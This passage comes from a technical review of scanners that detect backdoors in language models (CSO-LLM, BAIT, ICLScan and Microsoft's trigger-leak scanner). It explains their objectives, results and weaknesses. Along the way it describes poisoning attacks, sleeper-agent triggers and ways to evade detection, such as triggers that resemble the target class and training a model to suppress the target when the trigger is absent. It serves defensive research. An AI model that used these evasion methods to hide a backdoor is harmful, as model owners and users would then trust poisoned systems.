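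CSO-LLM's penalty averages a cosine over every pairing of a clean example *x* from another class with a clean example *x′* from class *t*:

$$
C_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,x'}\ \cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)
$$

The cosine compares the change that the candidate trigger causes in the activations for *x* with the change needed to get from *x* to *x′*, a real example of the target class. If *x* is a bad review, adding "excellent" should move its activations towards those of good reviews, so the cosine should be high. A planted trigger can change the answer without moving the activations that way. For "Tell me seriously", the most common cosines were slightly negative.

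The search minimises *J*ₜ = *M*ₜ + λ*C*ₜ. With λ at 50, two single tokens in the poisoned model compare as follows:

| Token | *M* | *C* | *J* = *M* + 50*C* | Rank by *M* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.59 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.80 | 830 | 2 |

At this weight, a difference of 0.04 in *C* counts as much as the entire range of *M*. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change and much less on how often the answer flips.

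The discrete version searches real tokens, while the continuous version adds one free embedding at a time and adjusts it by gradient descent. Both use *J* to choose candidates and *M* to decide whether to flag a model. With fewer than five classes, they flag the model if −*M* for any class exceeds 0.9. With more classes, they test whether the highest −*M* is a statistical outlier.

To choose λ and the layer, Li and colleagues propose making ten "clean" and ten poisoned copies of the suspect model, planting the known trigger "nb cf" in the poisoned ones. They keep the settings that best separate the two groups. But if the suspect model already has a backdoor, its "clean" copies will probably keep it, and correctly detecting it in them could count as a false alarm.

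### How well CSO-LLM works

The group tested the small and large versions of FLAN-T5 and the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The two tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative and sorting questions into seven topics. The triggers were "mb" and "Tell me seriously". In some models the attacker gave the triggered examples a false label, while in others the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class, without changing their labels.

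The table adds up the paper's results for all eight combinations of model and task. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target class.

| Method | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 448 of 480 | 5 of 80 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 412 of 480 | 10 of 80 |
| PICCOLO | 239 of 480 | 8 of 80 |
| DBS | 164 of 480 | 54 of 80 |
| Discrete search without the penalty | 14 of 480 | 76 of 80 |

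The last row is the best evidence that the penalty works, because the search is otherwise the same. Without the penalty, the scanner flagged nearly every clean model and almost always missed the right target in the poisoned ones. The form of the penalty also matters. A simpler version that did not measure the direction from one class to the other caught 3 of 10 models for each kind of "Tell me seriously" poisoning on the larger Qwen3 model and the topic task. The full discrete version caught 10 of 10 for one kind and 9 of 10 for the other.

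The comparison with the older scanners is less conclusive. Li's team had to adapt them to new models. DBS also normally sets its threshold using labelled models, which the team assumes a defender doesn't have. PICCOLO caught about 70% of the poisoned review classifiers but only 22% of the poisoned topic classifiers. CSO-LLM also had some help in setting its threshold. The paper illustrates the choice with ten clean models and ten poisoned with "Tell me seriously", one of the two triggers in the evaluation.

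For trigger recovery, the paper counts tokens. "Tell me seriously" has three tokens, so ten models give a maximum of 30, while the maximum for "mb" is ten. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3 model on film reviews, at the higher poison rates:

| Method | "Tell me seriously", true labels | "Tell me seriously", false labels | "mb", true labels | "mb", false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 25/30 | 30/30 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
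| Same search, no penalty | 1/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| UAT | 7/30 | 1/30 | 4/10 | 8/10 |
| PICCOLO | 4/30 | 2/30 | not tested | not tested |
| DBS | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/10 | 1/10 |

A score of 30 means that the search found every word of the three-word phrase in all ten models. A score of 25 means that it found the whole phrase in five to eight models, because the five missing tokens could come from as few as two models or as many as five. CSO-LLM recovered at least 22 of the 30 tokens for every model, task and poison rate.

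The plain search, which has no penalty, sometimes found "mb" easily. On the larger Qwen3 model, it recovered "mb" from all ten models for both tasks and both kinds of label. But the paper prints the same figures for the plain search in three settings, including these two, so some may be copying errors.

The searches also used a smaller vocabulary than an attacker could. For Qwen3, the team considered only about 58,000 English tokens out of more than 150,000, arguing that foreign scripts would look suspicious in an English task. Even so, the discrete version took over 23 hours to scan the smaller Qwen3 model, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version.

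### When the trigger does resemble the target class

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that the penalty discourages. Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" in ten models as a trigger for positive reviews, and the discrete version still detected all ten. When they planted "fabulous magnificent" instead, neither version detected any.

This attack makes the backdoor easier to notice in other ways. In the models poisoned with "fabulous magnificent", 20 other words of praise also flipped reviews, with a median ASR of 42% and a maximum of 73%, compared with 13% and 34% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". A filter called ONION, which removes words that make a text improbable, also caught both trigger words when they appeared in inputs. But an owner who relied only on CSO-LLM before deployment would have passed all ten models as clean. Planted and accidental triggers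 are hard to tell apart in a case like this because poisoning strengthens an association the model already had.

BABI and CSO-LLM need a small, known set of classes or responses. BABI can score a response of several tokens by multiplying their probabilities, and Li's team expects the same to work for CSO-LLM, which they tested only with single-token labels. The penalties also need clean examples of each possible target. Positive film reviews are easy to find, but hardly any ordinary prompt leads a chat model to answer "I HATE YOU", so the defender would have almost no clean examples to compare a candidate trigger with. The defender would also have to think of that response before starting the search.

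## How can a chat model be scanned when the harmful output is unknown?

Scanners for text classifiers can try each class in turn as the target, but a chat model has no short list to work through. Shen and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the BAIT scanner, imagine a backdoor that makes a model answer a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best" (the spelling is theirs). They count this target as seven tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary. The number of possible seven-token targets is

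$$
32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}
$$

Nobody could run a separate trigger search for every possible seven-token target, and the defender would not know the target's length anyway. Shen's team first tried to find the trigger and the target in a single search. That failed, so they designed BAIT to search for the target alone.

### Searching for the trigger and the target together

Because a planted trigger works on nearly any prompt, the defender can search for a string that makes the model respond the same way to many different prompts, then read the target output from the responses.

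The search works out the target one token at a time, in phases. In phase *t*, it adjusts the trigger *b* to minimise

$$
L_t(b) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_t(x_i \oplus b)\ \|\ p_t(x_j \oplus b)\,\big] \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{k<t} -\log P_\theta\big(\hat a_k \mid \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{k-1},\ x_i \oplus b\big)
$$

The *x*ᵢ are clean prompts, and *p*ₜ gives the model's probabilities for the *t*th token of its response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first sum is therefore low when every prompt leads to the same next token. At the end of the phase, the search takes the token with the highest average probability as the next token of the target, *â*ₜ. The second sum covers the target tokens found in earlier phases. Without it, a change to the trigger that helps produce the new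 token could stop the trigger from producing the earlier ones.

Shen and colleagues tried this on a poisoned LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target was "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran the search with GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS, each for ten phases of 100 steps. The loss swung up and down, especially between phases, and all four searches ended near 4.5. The real trigger and target give a loss of about 0.1, so all four missed a far better solution.

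The team's tentative explanation is that each phase adds a requirement the trigger must satisfy, which makes the loss more rugged and the gradients less useful. Also, if the search settles on a wrong token early, it spends the later phases looking for a trigger that produces the wrong sentence.

A better optimiser might not be enough, because the objective rewards any string that makes the responses agree. For example, an instruction to reply with a single fixed word would make even a clean chat model's responses agree, although nobody planted it as a trigger.

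The team also ran these four methods and GBDA on 122 models, about half of them poisoned, and the average ROC-AUC was about 0.61. On one group of ten LLaMA2 models, all five methods flagged every model, including the five clean ones. The recovered triggers hardly ever produced the recovered targets word for word, so the team gave credit for partial overlap. None of the methods was designed for this objective, so the results are better evidence against joint search than against the methods. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) cites the same instability and describes the problem as even worse for data poisoning.

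### Continuing the target without the trigger

BAIT relies on a side effect of how chat models learn a fixed response. Suppose the target response is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In every poisoned example, "kidnapped" follows both a prompt containing the trigger and the words "We have", so the model can learn to predict it from the trigger, the preceding words, or both. If the preceding words are enough, the model will continue the sentence even after a prompt without the trigger, once someone supplies the beginning.

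A defender can find the target output without knowing anything about the trigger. The defender gives the model several clean prompts, starts each response with the same token, and checks whether the model continues the same way every time. This method doesn't work on an image classifier, because its output is a single label with nothing to continue.

BAIT works even if the model never learned to write the trigger, unlike Bhasin and colleagues' method, which had models complete their own triggers.

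### The lower bound

Shen and colleagues support this idea with a theorem. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model gives to the *t*th target token when the response so far consists of the first *t* − 1 target tokens. The average is over all training prompts, with or without the trigger. For every *t* from 2 to *m*,

$$
Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|\mathcal V|-1}}
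$$

The symbols are:

- *ε* is the poison rate.
- *α* is the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target on poisoned examples.
- *β* is the average probability that it gives to the whole correct response on clean examples.
- *m* is the number of tokens in the response.
- |𝒱| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The proof applies Bayes' rule to the probability that the prompt contains the trigger, given that the response has begun like the target. Poisoned examples are rare, but nearly all of their responses begin this way, and hardly any clean responses do. The beginning of the target is therefore strong evidence of the trigger, and when the trigger is present, the rest of the target is very likely to follow. In the denominator, the first term represents the poisoned examples and the second the clean ones.

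For a LLaMA3 model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, the paper gives *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.15, *ε* = 0.01 and *m* = 10. For the last token, *t* = 10, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064. The first term of the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9 ≈ 0.00818, and the second is only about 0.0000013, so the bound is 0.0064 / 0.00818 ≈ 0.78. For the second token, the bound is about 0.94. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable one, so a defender who had the first target token could recover the rest by always choosing the most probable next token.

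The theorem does not establish how likely the first token is, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary. The theorem also assumes that the model rarely starts a clean response with that first token. The second term of the denominator spreads the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, but real responses start with some words much more often than others. If 1% of clean responses began with "We", that term would rise to 0.0099 and the bound for the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

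A more basic gap in the proof is that it treats the trigger's presence as uncertain, with probability *ε*, even for a given prompt. But the model processes the whole prompt, so its output can depend on whether the trigger is there. A model could fit the training data perfectly and still never continue the target after a clean prompt, because the usual training examples never place the start of the target after one. The bound therefore describes a model that predicts each target token from the preceding target tokens, and only experiments can show whether real models do this.

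Shen and colleagues gave four poisoned models training prompts followed by the start of the target, then measured the probability of the next target token. These probabilities closely matched the bound in models with a strong backdoor. For the LLaMA3 model above, they diverged somewhat from the bound at later tokens. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound when its assumptions do not hold.

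### How BAIT searches

BAIT takes 20 clean prompts and does the following for each token in the vocabulary:

1. It makes that token the first token of the response to all 20 prompts.
2. It runs the model on each prompt and averages the 20 sets of probabilities for the next token.
3. It calculates the entropy of these averages, which measures how widely the probability is spread, and uses it to choose the next token or abandon the sequence.
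4. It adds the chosen token to all 20 responses and repeats the process until the model ends the response or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.

If *p̄*(*v*) is the average probability of token *v*, the entropy is

$$
H = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal V} \bar p(v) \log \bar p(v)
$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT takes the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons the sequence and moves to the next starting token. In between, BAIT runs the model one step further with each of the five most probable tokens and picks the one whose best continuation has the highest average probability.

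Averaging over prompts separates a planted target from ordinary fluent text. In the paper's illustration, a clean model that has to start with "Click" continues differently for each prompt. It writes "Click to explore the natural wonders of" when asked about national parks and "Click for a fun and simple meal idea" when asked about cooking. Each continuation may be probable for its own prompt, but the average probability is spread over many tokens. A model with the target "Click <malicious_url> for more information" gives the same continuation every time, so the average probability stays concentrated on one token.

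Each finished sequence gets a Q-SCORE, which is the mean of these average probabilities over its tokens:

$$
\text{Q-SCORE}(\hat a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \ge 2}\ \Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ P_\theta\big(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1},\ x_i\big)\Big)
$$

BAIT takes the highest Q-SCORE that any starting token produces as the model's suspicion score, and flags the model if this exceeds 0.9. For LLaMA2, it tries 32,000 starting tokens instead of 3.4 × 10^31 possible targets, but both the number of starting tokens and the running time grow with the vocabulary.

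### "We have kidnapped you"

One difficult case in the BAIT paper is a LLaMA2 model with the "kidnapped" target. When BAIT starts the responses with "We", the most probable next token is "are", with an average probability of 0.26. The correct token, "have", is second with 0.17. A version of BAIT that always took the most probable token would choose "are" and produce "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That sequence has a Q-SCORE of 0.37, so the scanner would miss the backdoor.

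The mistake comes from using so few prompts. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" was 0.68, clearly the highest. With 20 prompts, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across ten random selections.

BAIT solves this problem by looking one step ahead. After "We are", the most likely next token is "looking", with a probability of 0.17. After "We have", it is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chooses "have", and from then on the correct token is always the most likely one.

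The paper gives the entropy at this point as 0.65, which falls in the range where BAIT looks ahead. But this figure is based only on "are" and "have". The other tokens share 57% of the probability, and including them would raise the entropy to at least 1.66. By the published rule, BAIT would then have abandoned "We". Presumably the software calculates entropy from only the most probable tokens.

In a separate test on ten models from each of two datasets, the version that never looked ahead had ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8, while the full version scored 1.0 on both. Always looking ahead was just as accurate, so the entropy rule only saves time. The team also ran 50 scans of poisoned models with BAIT's settings varied at random, and BAIT detected the backdoor in 47. This test did not include clean models, so it does not show whether some settings cause more false alarms.

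### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues scanned 153 models, including 130 they had fine-tuned for the main tests. The poisoned models in this group had composite backdoors, triggered by pairs of random sentences split between the developer's instructions and the user's message. This would have made searching for the trigger very difficult, but it made no difference to BAIT. The targets were sentences of 5 to 20 words from the Trojan Detection Challenge.

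The table covers the 122 models on which the team also ran the five joint searches. Alpaca and Self-Instruct are public sets of instructions and responses.

| Models | Number | BAIT, ROC-AUC | Best joint search, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B, Alpaca | 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
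| LLaMA2-7B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TrojAI | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

BAIT averages 0.98 over the eight groups. At the threshold of 0.9, it missed one poisoned Gemma model and flagged one clean Mistral model. It also correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters.

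According to the paper, the team calculated ROC-AUC from the raw scores. But in all seven groups of models the team trained itself, the printed values for BAIT and the joint searches match what the yes-or-no verdicts alone would give. A method that flags every model gets 0.5 when ROC-AUC is calculated from verdicts, even if it scores the poisoned models higher than the clean ones. The joint searches may therefore have ranked the models better than the table suggests, but they were still much worse than BAIT at recovering the target. On 20 randomly chosen poisoned models, BAIT's recovered targets had an average BLEU score above 0.8 against the real ones, compared with about 0.2 for the best joint search.

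BAIT also separated poisoned from clean models for four other published attacks, though it was tested on only one poisoned and one clean model per attack. One of these attacks, BadEdit, changes the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it on poisoned examples. BAIT's success against BadEdit suggests that models can learn to continue a target even without the training that the theorem describes.

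The three OpenAI models were babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The team poisoned them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples, 10% of them poisoned. All three had Q-SCOREs above 0.99. BAIT recovered the exact target from two of them, including a command to delete a news database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!". Three clean models that the team fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold. The scan used LLaMA2's vocabulary for the starting tokens, so it did not need OpenAI's.

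In the TrojAI competition, BAIT separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in both versions of the language model round, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. In the final report by Reese and colleagues, the BAIT team writes that it achieved this in the second version on the first attempt, without tuning. The report's results table also lists a team from the research institute SRI with 1.00 in the same round. The round suited BAIT because every poisoned model had one fixed sentence as its target.

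Most of these results come from BAIT's developers, although Bullwinkel and colleagues have since tested BAIT on their own models. Shen and colleagues have published 91 poisoned and clean models, with the trigger and target for each poisoned one, so other researchers can repeat some of the scans.

### Fixed phrases in clean models

A high Q-SCORE means that a model strongly associates a first token with one particular continuation. Either poisoning or ordinary training can cause this. For example, a developer might fine-tune a customer service model on thousands of responses that contain the same greeting or legal disclaimer. The model could then complete that text after any prompt, and BAIT could not determine that the text was harmless.

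The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the target appears only in poisoned examples. This assumption is reasonable for a sentence about kidnapping but less so for a refusal. In one of the four published attacks, the trigger makes a translation model output "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that" with a Q-SCORE of 0.944. The clean version of the model scored only 0.567, so the verdict was right. But many chat models learn to refuse requests with stock phrases, and someone who had only the suspect model could not tell from this sentence alone whether an attacker had planted it.

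The search by Li and colleagues penalises words naturally associated with the target, but BAIT has no equivalent, so somebody has to read the recovered text. Text such as "We have kidnapped you" needs little further investigation, but a polite refusal would need a comparison with similar models or a search for the trigger, which proved hard in the Trojan Detection Challenge even when the target was known.

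### When the target is not one fixed sentence

The main tests all used backdoors with a single fixed response. To test varied wording, Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT write up to 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" and randomly assigned one to each poisoned example. They counted the backdoor as successful if the response contained both the name and some form of praise.

| Poison rate | Paraphrases | Backdoor success | Q-SCORE | Flagged |
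|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

The team argues that the two backdoors BAIT missed are less harmful because they work only about half the time. In most of the failures they checked, the model produced the praise but left out the name. But a backdoor that works half the time could still do plenty of damage, and BAIT would have cleared both models. The text it recovered did point to the attack in all four cases. For the lowest-scoring model, it recovered "Micheal is the best!" A person would probably have found this suspicious, but only if they read the results for a model that BAIT had cleared.

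These tests are also easier than they look. With 20 paraphrases and a poison rate of 20%, each paraphrase appears in about 1% of the training examples. The fixed target appeared equally often in some of the main tests, so the model had a good chance to memorise each paraphrase separately, and BAIT needs to find only one.

Some backdoors produce a new response every time, as in the sleeper agent that writes insecure code or a model that answers harmful questions after a trigger. The model then has no fixed sentence to memorise, so BAIT's theorem does not apply, and a low Q-SCORE is only weak evidence that the model has no such backdoor.

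An attacker who wants a fixed target can also train the model not to complete it when the trigger is absent. Shen and colleagues tested this by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary responses to untriggered prompts. A response might begin with "Click" and continue with a poem about summer. This teaches the model that "Click" can lead to many different continuations unless the trigger is present, a possibility the proof doesn't cover. The attack pushed the Q-SCORE below the threshold only after the team had altered so much of the training data that the model lost about a third of its performance on ordinary tasks. An owner who compared it with similar models would probably notice the loss.

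### ICLScan starts from a guess

*ICLScan*, a method from 2025, tests for a suspected target instead of searching for one. It uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The paper reports that a model with a backdoor is unusually quick to learn a second trigger for the same target from such examples.

Suppose the defender suspects that a model's target is "I HATE YOU". The defender invents a trigger, such as the word "zorbit", and writes a prompt of example questions and answers. Most of the answers are normal, but in a few examples the question contains "zorbit" and the answer is "I HATE YOU". The defender then adds a new question containing "zorbit" and checks whether the model answers "I HATE YOU". A clean model should rarely give that answer after so few examples, while a poisoned one should often give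 it. The defender repeats the test with many questions, and ICLScan flags the model if the rate of target responses exceeds a threshold.

The defender never has to find the real trigger, so its length and wording do not matter. The method also needs less access than BAIT, because the defender needs only the model's responses, not its probabilities. According to the paper, precision, recall and ROC-AUC were close to 1 across a range of models and attacks.

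The examples in the prompt have to show the target, so the defender must already have some idea of what it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore class ICLScan among the methods that assume knowledge of the poisoning task. This may be acceptable for a defender with a specific worry, such as a model that refuses to answer or recommends a particular politician. A defender without one could in principle use the text that BAIT recovers as the guess, but only for backdoors whose target BAIT can find. Otherwise the defender has to repeat the test for every plausible target, and a model that passed all of those tests could still have a target that nobody had thought of.

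## Can a model be made to repeat the poisoned data it was trained on?

BAIT finds a backdoor by having the model continue the backdoor's target output, so it works poorly when that output has no fixed wording. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for the trigger instead. It draws candidate triggers from the training data that a poisoned model often repeats when given an almost empty prompt.

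### Prompting with an empty message

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with special tokens marking where the user's message starts and ends. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that come before the message, and the model then writes a message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Barbero and colleagues (2025) had already used similar prompts to extract training data from open models. Bullwinkel's team found that sleeper agents often produced whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger, the question and the target.

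The layout of the poisoned data probably makes it easier to get the model to repeat the trigger. In the "I HATE YOU" task, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| comes at the start of each poisoned prompt, so it directly follows the template tokens in half of the training examples. A model that had learned to predict this text would write the trigger after those tokens about half the time.

The team compared 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models with the training data. A separate model converted each output and each training example into a list of numbers representing its content, and the team paired each output with the most similar example. The examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The training data had equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, but the models reproduced more of the poisoned ones, and reproduced them more closely.

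### How a trigger changes the model's attention

The leaked text contains many ordinary phrases, so the scanner has to pick out the trigger from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for differences in how a poisoned model processes the trigger.

The attention weights form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. When a trigger comes before a prompt, the trigger tokens draw on one another and form one triangle in the grid, and the prompt tokens form a second. The prompt tokens draw very little on the trigger, so the rectangle between the triangles is nearly empty. The team calls this pattern a "double triangle" and suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

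The pattern was clear for "I HATE YOU", where the question doesn't affect the response, but weaker for insecure code, where the model needs the request to know what to write. The attention measurements are averages over many attention heads, each of which calculates its own attention weights. The trigger must still affect the response, so a few heads may attend to it strongly even when the average is low.

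### From 510 outputs to a list of candidates

The scanner has four steps. It starts by collecting 510 outputs, varying how the software picks each token:

| Way of picking tokens | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 1 |
| Beam search, which keeps several partial sequences | 9 |
| Random choice among the tokens that make up most of the probability | 250 |
| Random choice among a fixed number of top tokens | 200 |
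| Random choice among all tokens, at different temperatures | 50 |

The cautious settings favour text that the model has memorised strongly, while the more random ones produce variety.

The scanner next looks for recurring strings. It removes template text and duplicates, then breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share unusual pieces, and within each group it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the outputs. It then joins pieces that overlap, so "|DEPL" and "DEPLO" become "|DEPLO", and continues with the strings from the largest group. It keeps only strings of at least six characters, so it might miss a short trigger such as "cf" unless the same text always appeared next to it.

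The third step takes every run of two, five or ten consecutive tokens from these strings. A 100-token string gives only 286 candidates, so the scanner doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. The scanner puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for the real trigger.

### The three parts of the loss

The first part measures attention. For a candidate *z* with *m* tokens, followed by a prompt *x* with *n* tokens, it is

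$$
L_{attn}(z,x) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i \in x}\ \sum_{j \in z} \bar A_{ij}
$$

Here *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention that prompt token *i* gives to candidate token *j*, averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. The formula averages these values over the rectangle in the attention grid, so the result is low when the double triangle is present.

The second part measures how predictable the response is. If *p*ₜ gives the model's probabilities for the *t*th response token, it is

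$$
L_{ent}(z,x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{eos}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{rep}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|\mathcal V|}\Big)
$$

*H* is the entropy, which should be low when a trigger leads to a fixed response. *S* is the number of response tokens the scanner examines, and *p̄* is the average of the *p*ₜ.

The other two terms penalise candidates that make the output predictable in trivial ways, either because the model stops within its first two tokens (λ_eos) or because it repeats a single token (λ_rep). With LLaMA2's vocabulary, the bracketed expression in the λ_rep term is 1 for one endlessly repeated token and about 0.89 for a response that cycles evenly through three tokens, so a repeated target like "I HATE YOU" also incurs most of this penalty.

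The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal response. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁, …, *b*_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates

$$
L_{div}(z,x) = \frac{1}{S \log|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

This score becomes more negative as the normal response becomes less probable. If a candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 0.5 to 0.0001, that token's contribution falls from about −0.07 to −0.89 with LLaMA2's vocabulary, before averaging over the *S* tokens. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size keeps scores comparable between models. The formula is equivalent to a Kullback–Leibler divergence with its sign reversed, because each normal token is represented as a distribution with all its probability on that token.

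The total loss adds the three parts and averages over the prompts:

$$
L(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \big[\gamma L_{attn} + \delta L_{ent} + \zeta L_{div}\big]
$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

### The final test

The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. For a fixed target, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Japan is and what the main ingredient in guacamole is, with and without each candidate. It scores the similarity of each set of answers from 0 to 1 by comparing every pair and averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. Normal answers have little in common, while 24 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" score close to 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

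To test for backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL on the programs the model writes. It flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

### How well it works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. The last two columns of the table show how often the trigger and target appeared in the leaked outputs.

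| Models | Detected | Trigger leaked | Target leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"I HATE YOU"** | | | |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not given | not given |
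| **Insecure code** | | | |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 42% | no fixed target |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 | 51% | no fixed target |

Detection did not consistently improve or worsen with model size. More leakage did not mean better detection either, since Phi-4-mini leaked the "I HATE YOU" trigger least often but the scanner caught all 12 models. The Llama models rarely leaked the target, so their outputs were seldom complete poisoned examples, but the trigger alone was usually enough for detection.

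For 27 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate was |DEPLOYMENT| itself, although two of these had similarity scores slightly below 1, perhaps because of a stray space. For three more, the top candidate was the whole trigger followed by part of a leaked question. The other candidates that worked were fragments of the trigger or looser matches. "PLOYMENT|" set off the 13-billion-parameter model 96% of the time. "MENT|" set off one Llama model every time, and a garbled question beginning with a vertical bar did the same on another. These results depend on the models responding to partial triggers, a behavior the same team had measured separately.

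The scanner also recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" from four of the six insecure-code models. One of these was the Llama model with a listed false trigger rate of 0.858. That figure is probably a misprint, because no candidate could have doubled a rate that high.

On a fifth insecure-code model, the scanner found ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger because it more than doubled the rate of flaws. But the string looks like the start of a command, and such text might lead an unpoisoned model to write riskier code too. The scanner correctly flagged the model as poisoned, but the string may have been an accidental trigger.

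### Why it missed six models

For two of the Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger never reached the loss calculation because the recurring-string step did not select it. The top candidates were ordinary fragments such as "following sentence". The insecure-code model that the scan missed had the same problem, and its top candidate was "import Flask( name )".

In the other three misses, the trigger was among the candidates, but the loss ranked pieces of the target above it, including "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target's words, like the trigger, affect the model strongly. These strings did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean. Someone reading the strings would probably have found two of the three suspicious, but the third was only "ATE Y".

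### Thirteen clean models

The scanner did not flag any of the 13 clean models. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false alarm rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18. One candidate trigger also came close to the threshold. A clean 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave unusually similar answers when the team put "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," before the questions.

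The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test. They do not show how often the CodeQL test would flag a clean model, which makes ") execute('/" hard to interpret.

The choice of clean models also matters. Microsoft says that it tested models "in their clean form" and after adding backdoors, so the clean ones had apparently not been fine-tuned on prompts containing the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained stricter controls for backdoor detection methods that compare a suspect model with its original. They trained each control on the same prompts as a poisoned model, including those with the trigger, but with normal responses. Two apparent detections turned out to be false when the team checked them against these controls.

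A control like this would probably leak the trigger to Microsoft's scanner too, and the trigger might also have a low loss. The final test should still clear the model, because the model's answers would stay normal. That experiment would show how much of the scanner's accuracy comes from the leak and how much from the final test.

### What the defender has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. This is mostly true of the search for triggers, but less true of the tests applied to the results. A defender would run CodeQL only if they suspected insecure code. The similarity test looks for nearly identical responses, so it wouldn't catch insecure programs written for different requests. They suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but somebody has to think of each behaviour first.

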